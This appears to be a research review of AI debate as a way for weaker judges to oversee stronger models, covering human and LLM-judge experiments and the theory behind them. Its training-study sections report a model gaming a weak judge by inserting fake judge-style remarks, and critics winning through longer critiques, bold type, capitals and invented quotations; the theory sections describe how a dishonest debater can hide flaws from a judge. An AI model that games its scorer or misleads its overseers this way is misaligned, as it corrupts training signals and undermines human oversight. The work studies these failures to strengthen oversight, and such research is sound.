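When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would help little in supervision, because a developer would use the judge's verdict for training long before the effect wore off.

Judges who rely on a single adviser may not learn to distrust it. Jones and colleagues had some people talk to an AI system that always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, while a system that was always right persuaded people 38% of the time. When people got feedback after each answer, the system that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67%. Nobody can give supervisors this feedback on the questions where they most need help.

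### When an equal opponent replies

These results don't show that a lying debater would beat an honest one. The AI systems outdid people by writing more in the time available, an advantage that two copies of the same model with the same word limit don't have over each other. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, which is closer to the length of a human debater's message than to that of the AI's usual reply.

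In a debate, an opponent can also recognise a false claim and say so, which the people in these conversations could not do. A debate about a fact has a right answer that helps one side, whereas a change of opinion about a policy is not necessarily a mistake. Each argument may also have a smaller effect in a debate, since most judges read a finished transcript. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that people changed their minds more after a conversation with an AI system than after reading a 200-word message from one.

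The results still suggest that adding a second debater may not help human judges. If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, they may not be able to tell accurate refutations from inaccurate ones either.

In economic theory, too, a rival source helps only under some conditions. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) models sources that can misreport the facts but face a larger penalty the further they depart from the truth. Adding a second source helps when its opposition is strong enough and the competition is sufficiently disciplined. In a debate, the main penalty for lying is the risk of losing the verdict when the opponent exposes the lie. That risk disappears if the judge does not recognise that the lie has been exposed.

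Even with equal word limits, a debater who makes false claims can have an advantage, because refuting a claim can take more words than making it. A debater might state a false claim in ten words and leave the opponent needing 40 to refute it. With 100 words each, one side could make ten false claims and the other could answer only two or three. The opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Judges notice unanswered claims, as the judge of the spy story did, so a dishonest debater would benefit from making more claims than the opponent could rebut.

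A small change to existing experiments could test whether debaters win more often by making more claims. One debater would make many brief claims and the other a few well-supported ones, within the same word limit. Each would argue the true side in half of the debates, and each would read and answer the other's arguments. If the debater with more claims still won more often, the rules would have to limit the number of separate claims as well as the number of words.

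## Debates judged by language models in place of people

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from language models. This difference in scale explains why many debate experiments use an LLM judge, a large language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. A model costs little to run and can judge the same debate under a dozen conditions with no memory of its earlier verdicts.

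Researchers also want LLM judges for training. In a post about their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues write that a single attempt at a long task can contain millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which no person could read fast enough to score. They expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If that happens, experiments with LLM judges will test the method developers actually use, but they will still be indirect evidence about how a debate affects a person.

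### Early results on nine kinds of task

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used LLM judges in place of people to save time and money. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, which included questions about hidden texts, mathematics, logic and images.

Debate did less well when compared with letting the judge answer without help. When the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but judges who could read the text themselves did better still. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

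Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and sometimes made results worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges that do their own reasoning ignore the better reasoning they are shown. They also suspect that developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so they called for studies with human judges as a comparison.

### A critic who is free to agree

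*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a different kind of debate, in which neither model has to defend an assigned answer. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model from the same family sees the whole problem and the exchange, and judges whether the solution is correct. The consultant also defends its own solution, which makes the consultancy condition fairer than usual.

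The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy rewards a judge who accepts everything when most solutions are correct. For each kind of solution, correct or wrong,

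F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For wrong solutions, precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for wrong ones. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones.

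| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
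| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the original study, which covered code and logic, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. The gains in macro-F1 were 0.14 to 0.16, although one fell to 0.07 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. With mathematics included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings.

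One of the two gains in mathematics disappears when debate is compared with a judge given only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and 0.746 after a full debate, so the critic only reversed the drop caused by the proposer's defense.

A reader of the June post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, which could exaggerate the benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three original pairings where debate helped. Debate therefore did improve judging in those pairings, but by less than the macro-F1 figures suggest.

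Judges accepted 7 to 10 fewer wrong solutions per 100 verdicts, which accounted for most of the improvement. Since most solutions were correct, the accuracy figures imply that the chance of accepting a wrong solution fell by about 25 percentage points.

These scores depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with a different set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks and found problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a list of dates from the first day to the last, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the automatic test was written to accept only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so a sensible verdict was scored as a mistake.

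### Checking the critic or deferring to it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two original pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than a judge that saw only the solution, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.

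The judge must also check what the critic says. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and the critic objects that it gets 1900 wrong. A judge who checks works out that the program calls 1900 a leap year, remembers that it was not one, and correctly rejects the program. A judge who simply defers to the critic reaches the same verdict. But if the critic falsely claims that a correct program gets 2000 wrong, only the judge who checks will notice.

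The researchers read samples of the judges' written reasoning and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out independently. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 25% | 53% |

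The last two judges gained nothing from debate on these tasks. They checked less once a critic had spoken, but the critic in those two pairings was also no better than the judge. Either fact alone could explain why debate didn't help, and five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much the judges' own checking contributed where debate worked. The three judges that gained scored within three points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had copied its opinion. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, the score without a critic rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but the score after a debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. If the judge's checking had contributed much, the upgrade should have raised the score after a debate by more. However, the new judge was the same model as the critic, so it may have had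 little to add.

In the June post, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges are "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. On the programming tasks, the judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. If recall here means the share of verdicts that were correct, the judge did not always copy the critic, because it would then have scored zero when the critic was wrong. But if the critic assessed 85 out of 100 solutions correctly, a judge with these rates would wrongly overrule it about 11 times and rightly overrule it about seven times, so always copying the critic would have been slightly more accurate.

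The gpt-oss judge seldom checked, yet when its critic was wrong it had a recall of 0.564, higher than that of the judge that nearly always checked. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing models this way, because a better critic makes its mistakes on harder questions. Even so, a judge that writes out a check may be justifying a conclusion it has already accepted instead of testing the claim.

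Instructions to check can even do harm. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. In a sample of debates where Qwen3.5-35B had wrongly overruled both debaters, it had often invented counterexamples, some with arithmetic errors. Removing these instructions raised Qwen's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge then gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

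A correct verdict may also rest on a step that nobody checked. In a pilot debate about a mathematical inequality, the proposer claimed without proof that a straight-line sequence gave the maximum. The critic accepted this and checked the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so a judge who accepted it would be marked right with no reason to believe the central claim.

### Whether rebuttals are worth having

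One critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three original pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found no significant difference between one round and three.

The critic's freedom to agree may explain part of this. If a capable critic examines a solution and rejects it, the rejection is evidence even before the critic gives a reason, so deferring to the critic can work. In a debate with assigned answers, the two sides disagree whatever the truth is, so the judge can learn only from their arguments. The reader who objected to macro-F1 also complained that the critic format is an aid to grading rather than the adversarial debate researchers most need to test.

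Rebuttals may matter more when the judge cannot solve the problem alone. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic kept verdicts closer to the truth during training, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, adding the reply made no difference. People judging an unfamiliar subject may be more like the weakened judge, so these results are not a good reason to drop rebuttals from debates with human judges.

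### What happens when the verdicts become rewards

In the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on the judge's verdicts to see whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong American high school students.

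In the comparison condition, the judge scored solutions without input from a critic, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert remarks written to look like the judge's own commentary, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

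With a critic, the verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key set the rewards. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is only about two percentage points, from four debate runs and three without a critic. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy held up, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

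The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think players will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and complained about ambiguous wording in the problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. A prompt telling the critic that its first duty was to the truth made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode that instruction.

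In their post, Kenton and colleagues explain that they can partly accept a critic that lies, as long as the solutions improve, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the model that writes solutions. The debates can therefore produce a useful training signal, but they are not a good way to inform people, since someone reading them to learn mathematics would be reading false objections.

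Another experiment suggests that it is hard to convince a judge of the truth. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well when its reward was based on the answer key, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

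### Judges that already know the answer

In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known technologies, LLM judges read the same kind of debate as the human judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The table shows results for six of the LLM judges when they had no assigned belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
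| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy (p = 0.044) and Gemma-3-4B's loss (p < 0.01) are statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from almost three-quarters to no better than a coin toss. Two other small models also lost accuracy, but not significantly.

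Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models too weak to evaluate their arguments. But people improved, though they were presumably even further behind the debaters.

The starting scores offer a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, as did 11% of those who had been right. If a judge who began 85% correct switched at the same rates, the result would be

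0.85 × 0.89 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.81,

a loss of four points. At these rates, any judge who started above about 76% would lose accuracy, because there would be more correct answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. The losses of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o therefore don't show that they judged debates worse than people did. GPT-5.2 did better than this calculation predicts, and Gemma-3-4B did far worse, since it should have ended at about 74%.

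Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each technology, to create judges with less accurate beliefs. Debate then significantly improved the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. When told to hold a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. People who actually held the false belief had improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

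The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may only have been playing the assigned role. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a person who doubts that supersonic airliners existed, because that person doesn't also know that they did.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

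Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how well models imitate people changing their minds. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, the participants read three comments from an online forum, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's initial view, demographic details and personality scores.

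On average, five of the six models showed no significant bias towards one side in the final views they predicted. But their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models also predicted changes of view more often than people changed their minds, but the predicted changes were smaller, and most of the models predicted the neutral position too often. When the models also had to predict each person's initial view, all six failed to reproduce the final views.

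The models' rankings of the comments barely correlated with those of the people they were imitating. This suggests that experimenters cannot use a model to predict which argument a particular person will find convincing. However, the participants disagreed with one another about the comments, so perhaps nothing could have predicted their rankings well.

The study doesn't show that LLM judges give different verdicts from people on factual questions, because its topics were matters of opinion and LLM judges in debate experiments don't usually role-play a person. But the debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues suggest that they might, since AI judges and people differed over which debaters were persuasive and which speaking order favoured the truth.

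Models may also defer to advice more than people do. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which language models moved their estimates towards advice far more readily than human participants did. If this holds for debates, an LLM judge would overstate both how much a reliable critic helps people and how much an unreliable one harms them.

The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came from the same model family as the critics and may have missed the same errors. A human judge makes different mistakes, which could help in catching the critic's errors, but may not understand a criticism that a related model follows easily.

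The LLM judges in these experiments did not change between debates, so they retained nothing from what they read. An experimenter can still ask a model a new question while the debate is in its context. Carro and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 under assigned beliefs, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Such a test would not show whether a person can remember an explanation a week later and use it.

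LLM judges are more useful for finding ideas to test on people. One such idea is the difference between checking a critic's claims and deferring to the critic. An experimenter could test this by showing people short programs with explanations of what each is meant to do. One group would see only whether a critic accepts each program, and another would also see the critic's reasons. The critic would usually be right, but would sometimes make a false claim that people could check by hand, such as that a correct program gets the year 2000 wrong.

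If people defer to the critic, its reasons should add little to their accuracy, and they should accept its false claims about as often as its true ones. If they check, the reasons should help them most when the critic is wrong. Everyone could then look for the mistake in a new calendar program without a critic's help. Only someone who had worked through the objection about 1900 would know to try the year 2100.

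## Theory of how much the judge must understand, and designs that allow for judges' errors

The theory behind debate requires the judge to settle only one small point correctly, after the debaters have found that their disagreement depends on it. The judge therefore doesn't need to be able to find the mistake in a new calendar program. If the theory holds for real debates, a judge could reach a justified verdict on a question while understanding very little of it.

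### One path through a large argument

Suppose an AI system, the defender, claims that a new aircraft engine is safe. It gives ten supporting sub-claims, all of which must be true, and it could support each of these with ten more, and so on. Six levels down, the argument has one million end points, each simple enough for a person to check. Checking them all at one per minute would take about eight years of full-time work.

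A second system, the challenger, makes this unnecessary. It disputes one of the ten sub-claims, the defender splits that one into ten, and the challenger picks again. After six choices they reach a single end point, and the judge, who has read 60 supporting statements by then, checks only that one.

If the engine is unsafe, at least one sub-claim at each step must be false, so a challenger who knows where the flaw is can always lead the judge to it. If the engine is safe, an honest defender can make every statement true, and the challenger has no flaw to find. Irving and colleagues conclude that a single path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. The challenger must want to expose a flaw, because if the argument has only one, an end point picked at random will almost certainly be true and reveal almost nothing.

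Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the defender claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The defender must say how many are in each half of the range, and the challenger picks the half with the wrong count. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Numbers in dispute | Defender's count of primes | True count |
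|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 and 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add the counts at each step and then notice that 15 is three times five. For numbers up to about a million, the debaters would need 20 choices instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

At the end, the judge has good reason to reject the defender's answer but does not know that the right answer is six. The judge would do no better than before if asked how many primes there are below 32. So even when debate works perfectly, a judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the subject any better.

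Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show which questions a judge could answer with the help of debate. They replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in a reasonable time. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can solve itself, but with one adviser it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check. With two debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates judged by people.

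The judge may not even need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits (single ones or zeros) of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer to a question, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23. The number grows so slowly that doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

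### What the judge still has to understand

These results measure how many things the judge must check, but not how hard each one is to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the challenger says that the first mistake is on page 1,729. The debaters narrow their dispute to one step. They agree that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor must then be unique too.

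A judge who has never heard of functors can see that this follows, just as anyone can see that if a town has one mayor and every mayor has one deputy, the town has one deputy mayor. The judge understands the form of the argument but not its subject. The verdict also depends on the three statements the debaters agreed on, which the judge cannot check. Agreement between opponents is good evidence if each would gain by exposing the other's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both make.

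In the tree argument, judges must also accept the unusual rule that one false sub-claim defeats the defender, however good the rest of the case sounds. This rule would remove the advantage of making ten false claims when the opponent has room to refute only two, because one refutation would be enough. But Irving and colleagues worry that judges may not follow it. If a debater makes one moving argument and one weak one, a judge who sees the weak one refuted may still believe the moving one.

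The rule is also wrong for many ordinary arguments. A historian may infer who wrote an anonymous letter from the handwriting, the paper and the spelling, none of which is conclusive. A weakness in one of these does not refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. The judge must then decide whether 70% confidence in the handwriting evidence was too high, which is harder than deciding whether 15 is prime.

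### Flaws that nobody can find

The tree argument assumes that the challenger knows where the flaw is. Human trials at OpenAI, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020, showed what happens when the challenger does not. Irving, who had hired Barnes, described the trials in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. People debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Barnes kept finding ways for liars to win and changing the rules to block them, until she found one she could not block.

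In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument that sounds plausible but is false, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point it out.

In the engine example, suppose one of the million end points is false and neither system knows which. A challenger with time to examine 1,000 of them has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the judge sides with the defender whenever the challenger finds no flaw, false arguments will win if they are complicated enough. But if the judge accepts a vague complaint that something must be wrong, honest defenders of complicated truths will lose. The judge cannot solve this by understanding the end points better, because the debaters will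 rarely reach the false one.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem still has no good solution, and that other methods of scalable oversight could have the same problem once AI systems go beyond what people can reliably supervise. He has commented that later debate experiments were too small or too limited in other ways to detect it. In the debates about hidden stories, for example, the honest side could often settle the matter with one quotation, so a liar had little chance to hide a flaw among thousands of steps. Irving also said in the interview that when AI systems argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. If so, experiments with them cannot yet test the deep arguments in the theory.

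### Arguments that survive small mistakes

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a procedure that does not require the challenger to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses an estimate it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

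An estimator who suspects a hidden flaw can slightly lower the estimated probability of every sub-claim. If the main claim requires ten independent sub-claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance, the main claim has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will find it hard to show that any particular estimate is too low. A dishonest prover can therefore no longer win just because the estimator cannot name the faulty step.

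With this solution, small errors in the probability estimates could reverse the result. If each sub-claim has a 99% chance of being true, the main claim has a 90% chance, but if each has a 93% chance, the main claim has only a 48% chance. Nobody can reliably tell 93% from 99% for a difficult statement. The procedure therefore requires stability, meaning the conclusion must not depend on such small differences. Irving lists other requirements, including that the prover knows how to answer the sub-claims correctly. An AI system that reaches a true conclusion by intuition, without knowing why it is true, might not meet this requirement.

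Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, made stability a rule of the debate. Their example is a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose the defender says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrong or don't support it. A challenger who checks ten of the 66 at random will find at least one of these about 96% of the time.

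Now suppose the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If one of those 50 is bad, the majority is overturned, but a challenger who checks ten of them has only a 20% chance of finding it. Under the new rule, the challenger can win by showing that the defender's case is this fragile. Li and colleagues consider the rule natural for questions that depend on human judgement, because people should be suspicious of an argument that fails if they are wrong about any one of many uncertain points.

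They measure fragility with a number, ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. When the defender's claim is false, a challenger who chooses well at random has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. For the case with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is four. Over d levels of argument, the chance of reaching a false end point is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ.

With six levels of 99 papers each, there would be almost a trillion end points, but a challenger would reach a false one at least once in 4,096 attempts on average. The aircraft engine example illustrates how little a judge needs to check, but it is also one of the easiest arguments in which to hide a flaw. All ten sub-claims must be true at every level, so ρ is ten and the chance of reaching a false end point is one in a million.

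Li and colleagues also improve on prover-estimator debate with a procedure in which following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In the earlier procedure, honesty wins on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning reply may depend in a complicated way on what the prover does. The new procedure should make it easier to train debaters to be honest.

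However, both procedures cover the same kinds of question. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers people give to questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate made this assumption. To do substantially better, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their answers. Experimenters would need the same knowledge to tell whether a judge has understood.

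Neither procedure has strong evidence from studies with people yet. UK AISI lists prover-estimator debate as untested and suggests trying it with human participants. It also proposes making small changes to what participants see and measuring how much their verdicts change, because researchers may not be able to prove that real arguments are stable.

### When the judge is wrong about the end point

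Even if the debaters find the decisive point, the judge may get it wrong. Suppose a judge would be right about 99% of the million end points in the engine argument. The judge would be wrong about the other 10,000, and a dishonest challenger has to lead the judge to only one of them. The judge could therefore be wrong far more often than the 1% of the time we would expect if the debaters reached an end point at random. A dishonest defender can similarly split its claim so that the false part ends up in a statement that the judge wrongly believes.

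Debaters can exploit only errors that they can predict. If a tired judge sometimes presses the wrong button, neither side can plan for it, and asking the judge again will usually correct the mistake. But a judge makes a systematic error every time, so debaters can plan for it. For example, many beginners think a moving ball needs a force to keep it moving, and a debater who knows this can steer an argument about rockets towards that belief and win.

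In 2025, Irving proposed a way to allow for judges' errors. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. The challenger may reverse the judge's answers to any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. If the debaters had unlimited ability, the defender would win exactly when it had an argument that no allowed set of reversals could defeat.

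In the example with 99 papers, a limit of 5% would let the challenger reverse the judge's opinion of four papers. A defender with 66 supporting papers would still have 62 and win, while one with 50 would fall to 46 and lose. The engine argument would fail because the challenger has to reverse only one end point. Irving's proposal and Li and colleagues' procedure therefore both favour arguments that have more independent support than they need.

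ε is hard to measure well because it depends on which questions the judges are asked. Suppose all judges know only Newton's physics. They would be right about almost every ordinary question involving motion, such as how far a car travels before it stops, and their error rate might be under 1%. But they would be wrong about particles moving close to the speed of light. If trained debaters brought up such particles in every debate, a low error rate on ordinary questions would be no evidence that the verdicts were right. Developers can see which questions their trained debaters lead to, so they should measure errors on those.

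That measurement is hard because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could give a sample of end points to teams of experts with plenty of time and treat the experts' answers as correct. They could also raise ε until honest defenders could no longer win useful arguments, then lower it slightly. This would find the most cautious setting that still lets honest defenders win those arguments, but it might not be cautious enough.

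The rule may also give the challenger too much power. Questions relevant to one rare disease make up far less than 1% of all medical questions. If the challenger can choose what to reverse after learning the topic, it could reverse the answers to all of them and defeat any argument about that disease.

Results from human judges so far suggest that their errors may not be rare enough for this approach. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 42% of judges were wrong after a debate. In the hidden-story debates run by Khan and colleagues, even the more confident verdicts were wrong 6% of the time. These were verdicts on whole debates, and end points should be easier to judge, but experimenters would need to ask judges about end points separately to find out how much easier.

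### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge. If each of five judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

When p is 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 judges, this rises to 98%.

Under the same formula, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when a shared bias leaves each judge more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, majorities of five judges drawn from the same pools would have raised accuracy from 72% to about 86% on the missing quarterback, but lowered it from 29% to about 15% on the missing briefcase.

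Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer towards the judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members have different ones. If each judge is right 80% of the time on half of all questions and 40% of the time on the other half, the average is 60%. A majority vote of five such judges would be right 63% of the time, compared with 68% if each judge were right 60% of the time on every question. If debaters learned to steer every debate to the harder half, the jury would be right only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single judge.

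Juries are also less valuable in training, because a developer trains on thousands of verdicts and random errors largely cancel out even with one judge per debate. Systematic errors do not cancel, and a jury whose members share the same biases does not remove them either. Five judges per debate also take five times as much human time. A jury is therefore most useful when a single verdict matters a great deal, or when its members' different backgrounds remove biases that would otherwise affect every verdict.

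Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of group in their experiments on little-known technologies. They combined individual verdicts afterwards rather than asking groups of people to vote. In other sessions, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, or one person discussed it with two language models that argued for opposite answers.

| Correct answers | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
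|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| People who discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a mixture of models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

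The increases for both kinds of vote are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but voting itself seems to have contributed little. After the debate, 61.3% of individual verdicts were correct, and the simple majority was right only about one percentage point more often. The majority's increase looks large partly because it started lower than the individuals. Just under 48% of them were right before the debate, and a vote tends to make the result worse when most people are wrong.

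If the groups had three members, as the percentages suggest, independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would have reached a correct majority about 67% of the time. The majority was actually correct 62.5% of the time, which may mean that the judges shared errors but could also be chance. Weighting votes by confidence appears to have changed the outcome in only about two of 72 groups, so it is too early to say it works better than a simple vote.

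Discussion did not help people either. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, and the small rise after people talked with the models could easily be due to chance. The people in each group had all read the same debate, so they had little new information to share. Discussion might help more if each person read a different part of the evidence.

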